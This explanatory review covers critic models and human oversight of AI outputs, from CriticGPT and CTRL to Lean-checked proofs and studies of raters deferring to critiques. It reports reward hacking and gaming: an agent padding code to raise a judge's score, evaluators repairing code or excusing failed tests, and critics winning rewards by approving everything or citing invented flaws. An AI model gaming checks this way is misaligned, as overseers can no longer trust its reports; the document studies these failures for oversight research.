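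Checking a program by running it worked better than only reading it. When a model judged web pages from code and screenshots, the agent learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. This didn't happen when the judge saw recordings of the page being used in a live browser. For whole software projects, the evaluator model often read the code without running it and passed programs that looked plausible but were wrong. Some evaluators repaired the code before grading it, or excused failed tests. With better instructions, the strongest evaluator tested, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the best of up to four candidate programs 70% of the time.

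These experiments support Leike's worry about code that nobody may run. They show that automatic checks are hard to build and become less reliable as agents improve. But the team didn't compare the effort of checking an answer with the effort of producing it, or test whether people judge code better when they can see a model's critiques. Their most successful changes gave the judge more information, such as a record of the agent's commands or a working web page, which is also the purpose of an assistant in recursive reward modelling.

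### 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics allows a stricter check. In 2022 Leike described a hypothetical theorem-proving AI system whose proofs could all be verified by a separate program. Lean, a proof assistant introduced in 2013, can verify a proof once someone has rewritten it as code.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

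None of the three manuscripts came with Lean code. A mathematician can usually confirm a sign error quickly once someone points to the line, and critiques are meant to provide that help. But a mathematician who has confirmed one error still knows little about how many remain in the nearly 400 other manuscripts without Lean code, and OpenAI had warned that such results might contain mistakes. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that each result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. A mathematician could easily spend longer than that checking one manuscript by hand.

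About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics. Where the code proves the manuscript's main theorem, readers can know that the proof is correct without following it, but they still have to check that the code states the right theorem. According to a passage from the same post, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon, the code doesn't state the main result for about 38 of 290 theorems. OpenAI had never said that it did. One manuscript gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

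Recursive reward modelling assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing it. This holds comfortably for proofs in Lean, because Lean checks the proof and a mathematician only has to compare the formal statement of the theorem with the intended one, which is usually far less work than checking a long proof. The method works because the mathematician can write down exactly what counts as success. A user who wants a good novel or a sensible climate policy can't do that, and has to judge the novel or policy directly.

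## How a model is trained to write critiques

Training a critic model requires a way to tell good critiques from bad ones. Researchers first used example critiques written by people, and then people's ratings of critiques. Since 2025, many groups have instead rewarded critics for results, such as a correct verdict on an answer or a better revision of it.

### One model, six tasks

Saunders and colleagues used imitation. Labellers wrote examples of the work, and a language model learned to predict what they had written. The base task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. The researchers added five related tasks and trained a single model on all six:

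| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Base task | Question | An answer |
| Critiqueability | Question, answer | Yes or no: does the answer contain a flaw? |
| Critique | Question, answer | A flaw in the answer, described in words |
| Helpfulness | Question, answer, critique | Yes or no: does the critique point out a real flaw? |
| Conditional refinement | Question, answer, critique | A new answer that repairs the flaw |
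| Direct refinement | Question, answer | A better answer, written without a critique |

On the yes-or-no tasks, the researchers looked at how probable the model found each reply and turned the two probabilities into a score:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. The model needs these scores because it always produces a critique when prompted for one, even if the answer is perfect. The scores give a reason not to ask for a critique when critiqueability is low, or to discard one when its helpfulness is low.

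The researchers collected the examples in rounds, because most of the tasks take a model's output as input. Labellers first wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries, based on over 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia entries and web articles. A model trained on these wrote new summaries. Labellers marked whether each summary had a flaw, wrote critiques and wrote repaired versions. The next model wrote critiques, and labellers marked which were helpful. After every round, the researchers trained a model on all the examples so far. The critic was therefore trained on the kind of mistakes that models make, which may differ from those of human writers.

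Because the same model writes the answers and the critiques, it should be able to recognise as a critic any mistake it can recognise when answering. A separate, weaker critic might miss some of these mistakes. The model may still leave a mistake it recognises out of its critique, and the researchers measured how often this happens.

### Larger models as their own critics

A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but they are harder to spot, so it also has to get better at critiquing its answers.

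Saunders and colleagues tested this with five models of different capability, each criticising its own summaries. Fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries had no flaw that labellers could find, compared with more than 30% of the best models'. The better models' summaries were also harder for any of the models to criticise. Still, labellers more often rated the better models' self-critiques as helpful, even when the researchers counted only summaries in which a labeller had found a flaw.

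The training examples included more critiques of capable models' summaries, which could have favoured those models, though Saunders and colleagues thought the effect was minimal. They also ran the test on four artificial tasks, where a program could check every critique. In one, the model adds two six-digit numbers, and a critique has to name a wrong digit and give the correct one. The trend was less consistent on these tasks. The researchers saw no strong reason to think the trend reflects a general law, and they didn't know whether it would hold if reinforcement learning trained both the answers and the critiques, as the full method requires.

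Even the best model's critiques were helpful much less often than human ones. They were better than those of a model trained in the style of InstructGPT, which had not been trained on the task.

### Critique against other uses of the same compute

A good critique should help the model improve its answer. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had models revise their own summaries with and without a critique. To get better critiques, they had the model write several and kept the one with the highest helpfulness score (best-of-N sampling). They also kept the original summary if the model gave it a better critiqueability score than the revision.

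The larger models' revisions clearly improved on their first attempts. Small models gained almost nothing, and they did especially badly when they could not keep the original. For the larger models, revising with a critique seemed to help more than revising directly, but only if the critique was the best of several.

In roughly the computing time it takes to write several critiques, the model can instead write eight new summaries and keep the one with the lowest critiqueability score. This worked about as well as using the critiques. Writing eight direct revisions and keeping the best appeared to work better than either. The results were noisy, but they give little reason to use imitation-trained critiques just to improve a model's answers. In recursive reward modelling, however, a critique also has to show a person what was wrong with the original answer, which revisions alone would not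 do.

A more basic limit of imitation is that it trains a critic to write what a labeller would probably have written, without checking whether a new critique is true. A fluent but false complaint in the style of the examples therefore counts as a success.

### Planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues trained a critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF on contractors' ratings of its critiques. CriticGPT reads a question and an answer containing computer code, then writes a critique that quotes parts of the code and comments on each.

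A contractor who rates a critique of unfamiliar code faces the same difficulty as one who rates the code itself. The critique might claim that an obscure library function fails on empty input, and the contractor may not be able to tell whether that's true. The critique might also miss a serious bug that the contractor hasn't noticed either. Much of the code also has no serious bug, so critiques of it teach the critic little.

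The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written and describe the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractors then ran an existing critic on the altered code three times and checked that it missed the bug at least once. This requirement, which the researchers didn't strictly enforce, made the bugs noticeably subtler. The researchers replaced the critic twice during the project.

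The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one made from the contractor's own description. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the planted bug, whether it covered all the serious problems, whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints, and how good it was overall. The reward model learned from the overall ratings.

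Because the bug was planted, the contractor rating the critiques knows what it is beforehand and can tell whether a critique catches it, even if they aren't good at finding bugs. They still have to judge the critique's other claims for themselves, and the code may contain other bugs that ChatGPT introduced and nobody has noticed.

Contractors agreed with one another more often when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse, both on planted bugs and on ChatGPT's own bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the noisier ratings produced a worse reward model. This comparison used GPT-4 as the judge because the automatic results were too poor to justify paying for human evaluation.

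On average, planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find than the model's natural bugs used in the tests, each of which a contractor had already caught once. A critic trained mostly on planted bugs could become good at finding the kinds of bugs people choose to plant but remain weaker at finding the mistakes models make.

### How long should a critique be?

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include one that doesn't exist. Reinforcement learning increased the share of CriticGPT's claims that were correct, but sometimes left its critiques of natural bugs less complete than ordinary ChatGPT's.

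McAleese and colleagues adjusted this balance with a search that runs after training. The search forces the critic to start a comment by inserting the mark that opens a quotation from the code, and samples four continuations. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, forces another comment onto each of them in four different ways, and repeats this until it has done four rounds. That gives 4 + 3 × (2 × 4) = 28 candidate critiques. It then picks the one with the highest value of

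reward score + bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique comments on two passages and has a reward score of 1.0, while another comments on four and scores 0.7. A bonus of 0.1 per passage brings the totals to 1.2 and 1.1, so the shorter critique wins, but a bonus of 0.2 brings them to 1.4 and 1.5, so the longer one wins. The researchers could therefore make critiques longer or shorter by changing the bonus, without retraining the critic. For most of their tests they chose a setting that gave about four comments. They didn't know which setting would be best for training a policy, because finding out would have required a separate round of RLHF for each one, which was too expensive.

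### CriticGPT against human reviewers

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs, compared with 63% for natural bugs. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. The reviewers were contractors from the group that produced ChatGPT's training data. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example.

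McAleese and colleagues say the reviewers did poorly mainly because they wrote fewer comments, but also because they lacked knowledge of particular Python libraries and some of the bugs were hard to find. The researchers say that better human reviewers surely exist. CriticGPT had also trained on many bugs planted in the same way, an advantage that the result doesn't adjust for.

Critiques by human reviewers contained far fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than those by either model, although CriticGPT produced fewer of these than ChatGPT.

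To estimate the effect of the training, the researchers trained critics of several sizes and compared each with an ordinary ChatGPT-style model of the same size. Larger models of both kinds missed fewer planted bugs. The researchers extended the trend for ordinary models and estimated that one would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT run without its search. They call this extrapolation naive, and it covers only planted bugs, which made up most of CriticGPT's training. But pre-training with 30 times the compute would be very expensive, while CriticGPT's fine-tuning used less compute than ChatGPT's.

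### Rewarding the critic when the revision works

If a program can check the final answer, nobody has to rate the critiques. Xie and colleagues trained a critic called CTRL on competition programming problems in this way. The critic reads a problem and a first attempt, and writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict on whether the attempt is correct. A second model, which doesn't change during training, revises its attempt after reading the critique. Training maximises

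E[R(y)], where R(y) is 1 if the revised program y passes every test and 0 if it fails any

At the start, few critiques lead to a working program, so the researchers first trained the critic by imitation. They had a model write critiques based on the test results, including error messages, then trained the critic to produce the same critiques without seeing those results.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the critic writes a group of critiques of the same program, and each leads to its own revision. The training algorithm compares each result with the rest of the group:

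advantage = (R(y) − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two critiques out of eight lead to a working program. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful critiques get an advantage of about 1.7 and the other six get about −0.6. The algorithm makes the successful ones more likely and the others less likely. If all eight revisions pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from the group.

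The table gives results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, as percentages of all problems. The answering model and the untrained critic are both Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba.

| Feedback | Programs that pass | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained critic | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Critic after imitation only | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
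| CTRL, one round | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| CTRL, five rounds | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |

After imitation training, the critic's feedback fixed more faulty programs but also broke more working ones, so the pass rate did not change. Reinforcement learning stopped it from breaking most of them. The CTRL critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger model than the one it had trained with, whose pass rate rose from 20.6% to 25.5% after five rounds of critique and revision.

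CTRL did less well on a second set of problems, LiveCodeBench. One round of CTRL raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 32.3% to 33.4%, while the untrained critic raised it to 35.4%. In another test on those problems, 16.6% of programs revised with CTRL's help ran out of time, compared with 10.5% of first attempts.

### Helping without being right

When a critic is rewarded for the revision, its reward doesn't depend on whether the critique was true. If the critic complains about the wrong line and the model revising the code finds the real bug while checking, the critic still earns the full reward. An accurate critique earns nothing if the revising model can't fix the bug. The critic could also earn the reward by ignoring the first attempt and writing its own solution. This is acceptable if the goal is working code, but a person who relies on the critique to judge the code needs it to be true.

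CTRL's training seems to have done little to improve the critic's accuracy in judging programs. Xie and colleagues measured how well the critic distinguished passing programs from failing ones using an F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Reinforcement learning raised this score only from 68.6 to 69.1, although it raised the pass rate after revision by 40%.

Part of the improvement may also come from revising itself rather than the critique. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, from August 2026, tests this on writing tasks. A model's first drafts scored an average of 72.33. Revising each draft with the critique written for it added 2.78 points, and revising without any critique added 0.97, about a third as much. A generic critique added 1.01 points, and a critique written for a different draft added 0.55.

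In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of rewarding a critic based on the revised answer. They used mathematics problems with known answers and again trained only the critic.

| First answer → revision | r_refine | r_Δ | r_correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

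CTRL uses the first reward, r_refine. r_Δ subtracts the score of the first answer, which the critic can't change, so for any given answer both rewards favour the same critiques. Critics trained with either reward became too cautious. They rarely spoiled a correct answer, but they didn't get much better at fixing wrong ones.

With r_correction, critics became too aggressive, because spoiling a correct answer reduces the critic's reward by only 0.2. Suppose that a critic which urges a change repairs 30% of wrong answers and spoils 20% of right ones. Urging a change then raises its expected reward if the answer has less than a 60% chance of being right under r_refine, or less than an 88% chance under r_correction.

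The critic did not learn to tell right answers from wrong ones reliably with any of the three rewards. In each case, its verdicts became more accurate on one kind of answer and less accurate on the other.

### Rewarding a correct verdict

Xi and colleagues responded by training the verdict first. In the first stage, the critic earns

r_dis = 1 if its verdict on the first answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

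In the second stage, the critic's reward is r_refine + 0.2 · r_dis, minus a penalty for drifting from the first-stage critic. *RefCritic* (2025) had also combined a reward for judging correctly with one for improving the revision, after finding that imitation alone didn't produce thorough critiques.

The method worked better than either reward alone. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, a small answering model got 36.9% right without a critic, 46.1% with a critic trained by CTRL's method and 48.6% with one trained in two stages. The CTRL critic gave correct verdicts 69.3% of the time, compared with 82.8% for the two-stage critic. When the researchers told the system which first answers were wrong, accuracy rose to 53.3%, so the two-stage critic's misjudgements still lowered accuracy by almost five points.

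A critic can also judge answers correctly without helping to improve them, because learning that an answer is wrong helps only a little if the critique doesn't explain how to fix it. After the first stage, when the critic had trained only on its verdicts, 78.7% of them were correct. That was over nine percentage points better than with CTRL's method, but the revised answers were no better, at 45.9%.

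Xi and colleagues also examined whether critique uses compute efficiently. They had the model produce several answers to each problem and took the most common one. Doing this with critiqued and revised answers was more efficient than sampling three times as many plain answers. Critique did better here than it did for Saunders and colleagues, who used imitation, though the tasks were different and Xi and colleagues' critic had trained on math problems with known answers.

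### Shortcuts to a correct verdict

A critic can earn a high reward for its verdicts without evaluating the answers. If 80% of the answers are correct, a critic that approves everything will be right 80% of the time.

*Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to criticise each step of its own reasoning as it goes. After imitation training, the model approved 98.8% of its correct final answers but rejected only 11.4% of its wrong ones. The researchers then added a reward for a correct verdict on the final answer, since they had no record of whether the earlier steps were right. They applied this reward only to the words of the critiques, because the model could otherwise have earned it by giving answers that were easy to judge. The model then rejected 42.6% of its wrong answers, but its approval of correct ones fell to 89.8%.

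*LeanPRM* (2026) describes a reward that gives a critic nothing for approving every step of a flawed proof. The critic labels each step as correct or incorrect, and its reward is the share of correct steps it labels correct multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it labels incorrect. In a proof with eight correct steps and two incorrect ones, a critic that approves everything gets 1 × 0 = 0, although 80% of its labels are right.

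A critic can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Shao and colleagues found that a model trained to score proofs could earn the full reward when scoring a flawed proof, even if it described flaws that weren't there. They trained another model to check whether the reported flaws were real. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a similar check to reward a critic's analysis as well as its verdict.

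A critic's reasoning can also deteriorate during training. In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained critics to predict whether a proposed change to a machine-learning program would improve it, make no difference or make it worse. A critic earned +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for an incorrect one. During reinforcement learning, a critic that could reason in any form began to write shorter analyses and rely on superficial shortcuts, and its accuracy on new examples fell from 54.6% to 40.3%. A critic that had to compare the two versions on a fixed list of criteria improved from 55.6% to 60.7%. A larger critic of this kind reached 63.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much more general model without this training, scored 46.6%.

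Training a model to judge answers can also make it better at producing them, which is useful if one model does both. *Critique-Coder* (2025) describes a model trained both to write programs and to judge them. It scored 59.0 on LiveCodeBench, 2.4 points more than a version trained only to write programs. But a model trained only to judge did worse than one trained only to write, so training in judging can supplement training in writing but can't replace it.

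### Critics that change along with the policy

CTRL and Critique-RL train a critic while the answering model stays the same. In the full loop, the answering model keeps improving, so its mistakes change. A critic trained to catch careless errors becomes less useful once the answering model stops making them.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, trained both models at once on tasks such as online shopping and simulated science experiments. They also collected the policy's failed attempts from early, middle and late in training and had another model describe what had gone wrong. The common causes of failure changed during training.

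In their method, called ECHO, an external scorer rates the policy's first attempt (s₁) and its revision (s₂) on a scale from 0 to 1. The critic earns

r = ln((1 − s₁ + 0.1) / (1 − s₂ + 0.1))

The logarithm gives more weight to improvements near the top of the scale. Raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 gives the critic a reward of about 0.05, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 gives about 0.29. A reward based on the plain difference in scores would be the same for both, and would do little to train the critic to find the last small faults in a good attempt. A revision that lowers the score gives the critic a negative reward.

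A small policy averaged 77.9 across four kinds of task with ECHO and 70.6 with ordinary reinforcement learning. On the science tasks, it scored 68.6 with a frozen critic and 79.1 with no critic. Some of that loss may come from a poor critic rather than an outdated one, because a critic frozen from the start also gets no training. The shopping tasks give better evidence that critics go out of date, because there the frozen critic could look strong early on, but the policy's progress slowed later.

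ECHO needs a trustworthy score, which writing tasks lack. For these tasks, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* uses a large language model as the judge. The judge reads the instruction, first draft, critique and revision together. It grades whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the revision followed the critique, whether the intended part improved, and whether the result still fits the instruction. Its overall score, from 1 to 10, is the critic's reward. A false critique should therefore score badly even if the revision is better than the draft, and so should a sound critique that the policy ignores.

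Training alternates between the critic and the policy. The critic first trains against the current policy. The policy then revises its first drafts using the new critic's advice, and a judge that can't see the critiques picks out the revisions that are better. The policy trains to prefer these revisions to the first drafts, so that it learns to write the better version straight away. The researchers repeated this for three rounds.

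They compared the finished policies on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks:

| How the critic was trained | Policy's score |
|---|---|
| No critic (original policy) | 72.33 |
| Rewarded for the quality of the critique alone | 75.18 |
| Much larger critic, no extra training | 75.41 |
| Rewarded for the better revision alone | 75.63 |
| Rewarded by the combined score | 75.96 |
| Combined score, critic and policy in alternation | 76.72 |

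The differences between the rewards are small. The researchers tested each policy three times but seem to have trained it only once, so the combined score's 0.33-point lead over the revision reward could be due to chance. Alternating the training made a larger difference, which human readers noticed. Three students compared texts for 50 prompts, and the majority preferred the policy from alternating training on 36 prompts and the other policy on five.

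The judge remains a weak point, because both models learn whatever it rewards. A second judge, from a different company, chose the same best critique 89.5% of the time, so the scores don't merely reflect one model's preferences. But two language models can share a preference, such as for longer or more polished text. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in ECHO, where the critic may learn to exploit a biased external scorer and pass the bias on to the policy.

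Critics trained in this way also adapt to the model that uses their critiques. When the researchers replaced the critic with one trained for a weaker policy, the gain on WritingBench fell from 3.63 points to between 2.29 and 2.75. Larger untrained critics wrote critiques that the judge rated more highly when it assessed them separately from the revisions, but the revisions were hardly any better on average. A critique that a particular model can act on may not be the one a person needs to judge the answer.

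## How people judge answers with the help of critiques

Researchers have compared raters who were given critiques with raters who judged answers alone. The critiques helped people list flaws far more reliably than they helped them decide which answer was right.

### Eight critiques or none

Saunders and colleagues asked labellers to write down every flaw they could find in a summary. Half of the labellers worked without help. The others saw up to eight critiques from the researchers' best model, sorted by the model's own helpfulness scores, which the labellers could also see. They could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it. The researchers used longer texts than those in the training data because they expected help to matter more for longer texts.

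Each question had three summaries. The model wrote one, and a labeller wrote an honest one and then a misleading one with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Six other people each judged one summary, so that every summary had one reader with critiques and one without.

Labellers who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws. Most of the flaws they reported came from the model's critiques, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. The biggest increase was in minor flaws and missing information, but they also found more major and critical flaws.

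With critiques, labellers also gave the model's summaries lower ratings, averaging 4.9 out of 7 compared with 5.6 without critiques. They found fault with 78% of the summaries, up from 54%.

People who read eight critiques may accept some that are wrong, so a lower rating isn't necessarily more accurate. To check this, the researchers went back to the people who had written the misleading summaries and knew which flaw they had planted. These writers checked whether the labellers had found that flaw and judged whether the labellers' other critiques were valid.

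| Misleading summaries | No critiques | Eight critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |

The planted flaws are the best evidence that the critiques helped, because these flaws were certainly real. But labellers with critiques still missed them more than half the time. They also reported more critiques in total, and about the same share were valid, so the number of invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

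The critiques did not slow people down much. Labellers took about a minute longer for each additional flaw they reported, and once the researchers allowed for this, the difference in time disappeared. An earlier test compared three amounts of help:

| Critiques shown | Minutes per summary | Flaws reported per summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 |
| Four | 5.82 | 1.06 |
| Eight | 6.26 | 1.31 |

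The second four critiques added almost as many flaws as the first four. The differences in time are small enough to be noise.

Saunders and colleagues also tried highlighting the passages that supported each critique. The highlights saved labellers a little under a minute but didn't help them find more flaws. Highlighting any wording that the critique shared with the text saved almost as much time.

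The critic was trained on critiques written by the same group of labellers, so it helped them apply their own standards more carefully to a task they could already do. The experiment can't show whether critiques would help people judge work beyond their ability.

### Choosing between two answers

RLHF usually relies on comparisons, so Saunders and colleagues had first tried using critiques to help people choose the better of two answers. They used the combined choices of five people who had no help as a stand-in for ground truth. Critiques written by people made a single labeller's choices more accurate, while those written by the model led to a small improvement that could have been noise. The researchers dropped this design because it needed much more labelling to detect any effect. The stand-in was also imperfect, because five unaided people can all miss the same flaw, and a labeller whose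 critique revealed it would then be counted as wrong.

In a better check, McAleese and colleagues used pairs of programs for hard competition programming problems, where one program in each pair passed all the tests and the other failed. Contractors saw both programs with a critique of each and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. The critiques did not help them significantly.

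The researchers suspected that the critic had too little computing time. They had sampled many programs to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, but only one critique per program. They also used an early critic without the search that later improved CriticGPT. The result may therefore be weak evidence about stronger critics, but it shows that a critic can be good at finding planted bugs and still not help people pick the right answer.

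### What contractors added to CriticGPT

In the main experiment with people, McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a review form that CriticGPT had already filled in. Contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own.

On code with natural bugs, contractors who had CriticGPT's help wrote much more thorough critiques than contractors working alone. Their critiques were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. Contractors working alone included the fewest of these.

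Even when the researchers adjusted the length of CriticGPT's critiques, the teams made fewer false or trivial claims than CriticGPT did at the same level of thoroughness. Contractors deleted comments more often than they added them, so they probably helped mainly by removing bad ones.

Other contractors didn't value this contribution much. They preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted people 60.4% of the time, and CriticGPT's own critiques to the same human ones 62.8% of the time, a difference within the margin of error.

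The researchers also ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly unrelated to code, that a first rater had called "flawless". Whenever the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters saw "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings to only 6%.

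Some of this difference comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers where the critic reported a problem. The figure also depends on whether the reviewers were right to agree. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing bugs that CriticGPT invented.

### Deferring to the model

The main risk of using critiques is that people accept false ones because they sound confident. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, in which case the human rater would add nothing.

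In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well people judge a model they know is usually right. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, questioned a language model, and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right for three of the four.

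Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but anyone who had simply copied the model's answers would have scored 75%.

Before the conversation, half of the participants also read two arguments written by a model, one for each answer. They moved less towards the model's answer and did better on the questions the model got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the researchers found no significant benefit from the arguments.

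In 72 cases, a participant answered correctly even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself, worked out the right answer from its replies, or did both. A person who reads a fixed list of critiques can't question the critic in this way.

In a second study, people searched the internet to check long answers by GPT-4. Some also had the model's guidance on how to research its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

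Bowman and colleagues had reported more encouraging results in 2022. In their experiments, people talking to a model outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those data and concluded that part of the improvement probably came from what the people already knew. A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest can do better than either alone, without spotting a mistake in the model's reasoning. This strategy works less well as models learn more of what people know.

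### Looking only where the model points

People may also stop searching for flaws themselves. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) observed this in 29 developers who reviewed short programs with deliberately inserted problems. Each developer was assigned one program to review alone, one to review starting from a review by ChatGPT, and one to review starting from a review that named every inserted problem. The researchers wrote this last review themselves but presented it as automatic.

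Developers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised. Those given its review commented mostly on the parts of the code it mentioned, while developers working alone commented on a much wider range of places. Developers found more minor problems with the review than alone, but they didn't find a greater number of serious ones. Even the complete review saved no time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

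ChatGPT was not trained specifically as a critic for this experiment, and a better critic might have identified more of the serious problems. But readers who check only the problems a critic identifies will miss any others.

The work needed to reject a suggestion also affects how people judge it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked entries that a model had extracted from emissions tables. When they had to supply a correction for every entry they marked as wrong, they corrected fewer entries and let more errors through. They also wrongly changed fewer correct entries, so their overall accuracy rose from 66% to 68%. People with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate, mainly because they let fewer errors through. If raters can accept a critique with one click but must write an explanation to reject it, they may accept too many critiques.

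The effect is harder to detect when there is no right answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 people made more than 7,000 judgements on subjective labelling tasks. Suggestions from a model didn't make them faster, but did make them more confident, and their labels became more like the model's.

The researchers then tested the models against these labels. For some categories, a model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, was up to 0.56 higher than against labels from people who had worked without suggestions. The model appeared much more accurate because people had copied its suggestions. Agreement between a critic and the people who read its critiques can be misleading for the same reason.

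### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) looked for a form of help that people could use without deferring to it. Working mainly at Google DeepMind, they asked raters whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were factually accurate. They had reliable answers for 1,918 sentences.

Their assistant split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict as the assistant's confidence.

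The assistant was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of unassisted raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the assistant only 60.5%. Using the raters' verdict for those sentences and the assistant's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested whether the assistant could help people with the sentences that were hard for the assistant itself. One group of raters worked without the assistant, and nine other groups each saw a different selection of its output. The table compares some of these nine groups with the unassisted one.

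| What raters saw | When the assistant's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | More accurate (79.3%, against 71.3% alone) | No clear change (64.0%, against 61.5% alone) |
| Verdict | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | More accurate (86%) | Less accurate |
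| All of these and confidence | More accurate (84%) | Less accurate |
| Opposing arguments for "accurate" and "inaccurate" | No clear change | No clear change |

Reasoning with a verdict helped people most when the assistant was right but misled them when it was wrong, so it didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy. Search results with quotations were the only form of help that did, raising accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations could still be useful when the assistant had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

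The opposing arguments may have failed because people ignored them. They were twice as long as the next longest form of help, and the assistant had not been trained to argue for both sides.

In a further round, the researchers collected several ratings per sentence from people who saw the search results and quotations. Using the majority verdict for the hard sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of this improvement may be due to practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again.

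With practice, individual raters working alone went from judging 75.1% of all the sentences correctly in the first round to 82.7% in a later one. By then, quotations no longer gave them a significant advantage on the hard sentences, and the assistant's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. An assistant that helps new raters can therefore become useless or harmful as they gain experience.

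A critique, like a verdict, asserts that something is wrong, but it can also quote the passage that would show whether this is true. Jain and colleagues didn't test critiques, but their results suggest that raters should see the quotation and decide for themselves. The results also suggest that showing labellers a confidence score next to each critique, as Saunders and colleagues did, could do harm.

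### OpenAI's code reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its coding model, Codex. The reviewer automatically checks every pull request (a proposed change to shared code) at OpenAI. In October 2025 it also handled more than 100,000 external pull requests a day.

CriticGPT read a short piece of code in isolation, while the new reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs. With this access, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

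The team chose to favour precision, the share of comments that are correct, over recall, the share of real bugs that the reviewer finds. They reasoned that developers will stop using a reviewer that wastes their time, and it then catches nothing. A comment is worth making if this value is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

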